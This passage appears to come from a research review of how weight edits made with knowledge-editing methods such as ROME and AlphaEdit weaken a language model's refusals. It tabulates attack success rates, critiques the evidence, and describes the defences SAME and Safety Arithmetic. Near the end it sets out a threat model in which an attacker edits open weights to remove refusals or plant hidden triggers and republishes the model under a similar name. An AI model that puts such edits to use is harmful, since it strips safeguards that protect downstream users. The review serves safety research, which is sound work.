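The closest thing to that test comes from *Safety Arithmetic*, by Hazra and colleagues, the same team as the original study. It introduces NoIntentEdit, a set of about 40 harmless questions with harmless answers. Some are ordinary, such as how many hours adults should sleep. Others touch on the topics of the harmful question sets, such as the long-term effects of bullying on its victims.

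The team used ROME to make single edits to Llama-2-7B-chat and tested the edited models on five sets of harmful questions. AdvBench (about 500 harmful instructions) and HEx-PHI (330) are public safety tests. The table compares attack success rates after harmless and harmful edits.

| Test questions | Unedited | After a harmless edit | After a harmful edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 19.8% | 25.2% | 21.9% |
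| DangerousQA | 8.5% | 13.5% | 14.5% |
| HarmfulQA | 24.0% | 25.2% | 26.8% |
| NicheHazardQA | 31.6% | 38.4% | 46.9% |
| HEx-PHI | 42.4% | 43.6% | 45.5% |

The harmless edits made the model less safe on all five sets. On NicheHazardQA, they raised the rate by about 7 points, compared with about 15 for the harmful edits. Averaged over the five sets, the rise was 3.9 points for harmless edits and 5.9 for harmful ones. On AdvBench, the harmless edits raised the rate more than the harmful ones did.

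If these figures are right, an edit can weaken refusals without adding a harmful answer. In one example, the team edited in the answer about the effects of bullying. The model then answered a question about frightening and controlling people that it had previously refused.

The evidence is weak, though. The rises on HarmfulQA and HEx-PHI are little more than one point each, and the team reports no repeat runs that would show how much the rates vary by chance. They also describe NoIntentEdit as a set of edits that can make a model less safe, but don't explain how they chose those edits. If they chose them after seeing the damage, a typical harmless edit would do less damage.

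The wording of the test may also have mattered. The team prompted the model to provide only the answer, which could discourage refusals and may help explain why their starting rates for Llama-2-7B-chat are so high. If a model is already close to complying, a small change might be enough to make it comply.

These results don't necessarily contradict those of Wang and colleagues. The two teams used different models and editing methods, and Wang and colleagues report no results for harmless edits made with ROME. When they used it to make 100 harmful edits to Llama-3-8B, the model collapsed. The harmless edits also differed. CounterFact edits replace one short fact with another, while NoIntentEdit edits write in a full answer, often on a sensitive topic. An edit close to a harmful topic may well weaken refusals on that topic even if the edit itself is harmless. That would fit the topic-specific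 damage in the original study, but none of these experiments varied the topic and the answer separately.

### Thousands of harmless edits

Editing in many ordinary facts can also weaken the guardrails somewhat. With AlphaEdit, the attack success rate against Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 12.3% after 500 harmless edits to 16.7% after 1,500 and 21.0% after 2,000, then fell to 17.9% after 2,500. Wang and colleagues suggest that the fall reflects a decline in the model's general ability. After 2,500 edits, the rate was 14.9% with MEMIT and 16.4% with NSE.

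These effects are small compared with those of harmful edits. With AlphaEdit, 2,000 harmless edits added about 9 points to the unedited model's rate. When 50 in 1,000 edits were harmful, the increase was 31 points.

Suresh and Hariharan made up to 10,000 harmless edits in their reproduction of AlphaEdit. They tested the models on XSTest, which mixes unsafe prompts that a model should refuse with harmless ones that only sound dangerous. Llama-3-8B scored 0.84 out of 1 before editing and between 0.70 and 0.84 up to 5,000 edits. At 6,000 edits, the score dropped to 0.33 and stayed there.

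Some of the model's other abilities collapsed at the same point as this apparent sudden loss of safety. Between 5,000 and 6,000 edits, its score on BoolQ, a reading test with yes-or-no questions, fell from 0.61 to 0.15. Suresh and Hariharan also found that edited models produced incoherent text, although they couldn't rule out a fault in the code. A model that treated every prompt the same way would score 0.33 on the safety test, if the test has equal numbers of both kinds of prompt and averages the scores for each. So the score can't show whether the model had started to comply with harmful requests or had stopped giving usable answers.

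Li et al. conclude that even a few dozen edits can compromise a model's safety, but neither of their two safety tests measures refusal. In ToxiGen, the model classifies statements as hateful or harmless, and in their version of TruthfulQA, it answers multiple-choice questions. A model could do well on both and still help with a harmful request.

The changes were also small. Llama-2-7B-chat scored 51.8% on ToxiGen before editing, 48.7% after 20 edits with ROME and 51.4% after 100. By then its score on MMLU, the general knowledge exam, had fallen from 45.2% to almost zero, so the apparent recovery on ToxiGen means little. Several badly damaged models scored either 43.3% or 56.7% on ToxiGen. These scores add up to 100%, as they would if each model gave every statement the same label.

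The experiments suggest that the damage comes mainly from edits about something harmful. Changing the weights is not enough to cause the large effects, since editing in a thousand ordinary facts left refusals almost intact. It's still unclear how much of the damage comes from the harmful answer and how much from the sensitive topic. Very long series of harmless edits also weaken refusals, but mostly as part of a general decline in the model.

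### Editing with a safety direction

SAME, the method Wang and colleagues propose, tries to prevent the damage while the edit is being made. It starts by estimating what separates a safe response from an unsafe one inside the model. The researchers gave the model the same harmful questions under two instructions, one that led it to refuse and one that led it to answer. They recorded the internal state h in the last edited layer each time, and fitted a simple linear function T that turns the "answer" states into the "refuse" states. For any state h, the safety direction is then

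d = (T(h) − h) / ‖T(h) − h‖

This is an arrow of length one that points from the current state towards the corresponding safe one.

SAME uses the arrow twice. Like other methods, it searches for a change Δh to the internal state that makes the new answer likely. But it looks for the change that maximizes

log P(new answer) + α(Δh · d)

The second term rewards changes that point in the safety direction, and α sets the strength of this reward. The method adds a similar reward when it calculates the new weights. AlphaEdit restricts weight changes to protect general knowledge, and the method extends this restriction to protect safe responses to harmful questions too.

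The researchers switched off parts of SAME to see which ones helped. When 200 of 1,000 edits were harmful, Llama-3-8B had an attack success rate of 54.1% with AlphaEdit and 31.7% with SAME. With both uses of the safety direction switched off, SAME's rate was 42.0%, still lower than AlphaEdit's. Much of that remaining improvement probably comes from protecting the safe responses, although the two methods also differ in other details. Compared with the overall result, this is better evidence that edits damage refusals by changing weights the refusals use.

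SAME worked much better on Qwen3-4B than on Llama-3-8B. After 100 harmful edits, Qwen3-4B's attack success rate rose only from 9.7% to 10.6%, compared with 27.0% under AlphaEdit. Llama-3-8B's rate doubled, from 12.3% to 25.7%. That is lower than with any other method in the comparison, but Wang and colleagues describe the results as "very close" to the unedited model, which isn't true of Llama-3-8B. SAME did well on both models with harmless edits, and Llama-3-8B's rate was still 12.6% after 2,500 harmless edits.

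The paper gives no efficacy scores for the runs with 100 harmful edits, so some of SAME's advantage there could come from edits that failed. In the mixed runs, efficacy stayed above 99% even when half of the edits were harmful. If that figure covers the harmful edits, SAME lets a model learn a harmful answer but limits how far the effect spreads.

SAME adds little time to editing once the preparation is done. For Qwen3-4B, preparation took about 40 minutes, and 100 edits then took 421 seconds, compared with 419 for AlphaEdit. But SAME only helps people who choose to use it, such as a developer who applies a large batch of edits without checking each one. Someone who wants to weaken a model's refusals can use another method. Wang and colleagues also point out that false statements often look harmless, so SAME may let through dangerous misinformation, such as false medical claims.

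*Safety Arithmetic* describes a way to repair models that have already been edited. The method removes weight changes associated with harmful answers from around the edited layer, then steers the model's internal states towards safe responses while the model runs. After a harmless edit, Hazra and colleagues used it to cut the attack success rate on AdvBench from 25.2% to 6.0%. AdvBench is a fairer test than NicheHazardQA because the data for the repair came from NicheHazardQA.

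Researchers have also tried to make models safer by editing them. Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* that this worked reliably only for certain models, some languages and a few unsafe behaviours at a time. They also found that some models seemed safer only because they repeated meaningless text.

### Why this matters for public models

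Safety training seems to leave refusals easier to damage than a model's other abilities. In the experiments on Llama-3-8B with MEMIT, including 50 harmful edits doubled the attack success rate, but the MMLU score was 0.59, compared with 0.57 for harmless edits alone. As in the original study, the capability test did not detect the damage.

This matters most for models whose weights are public, because anyone can edit a copy and distribute it. A company that keeps its weights private can control who edits them and test the model again afterwards.

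In *Position*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue that this makes knowledge editing a serious safety risk. Editing tools are free and easy to use, and a method such as ROME needs only one example and changes at most 1% of the weights. Other researchers have used such tools to insert biases, false claims and hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. Platforms for sharing models accept modified versions without verifying the changes. An attacker could therefore publish a harmful version as an improvement on the original, perhaps under a similar name, and few users would think to check.

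The argument assumes that the attacker has the weights, that the edit leaves the model's other abilities intact, and that people download the result without testing it for safety. The first assumption holds for any model whose weights are public. The second is reasonable for a few edits but not for many edits made with ROME, since Li et al. found that 50 harmless edits cut the MMLU score of Llama-2-7B-chat from 45.2% to 27.0%. The third depends on the user, and a short test with harmful questions on several topics would catch many of the changes described here.

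Youssef and colleagues also cite the original study as evidence that one harmful edit increases unethical answers on other topics as well as its own. The increase on other topics was only about two points on average, so a single edit of that kind is of limited use to an attacker. Someone with the weights could also remove refusals by ordinary retraining, but editing takes fewer resources and is harder to notice.

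Most of these experiments used models with between four and fourteen billion weights. Larger size alone doesn't seem to protect a model, because a 2026 study found that a weight edit could remove refusals from a model with 320 billion weights.
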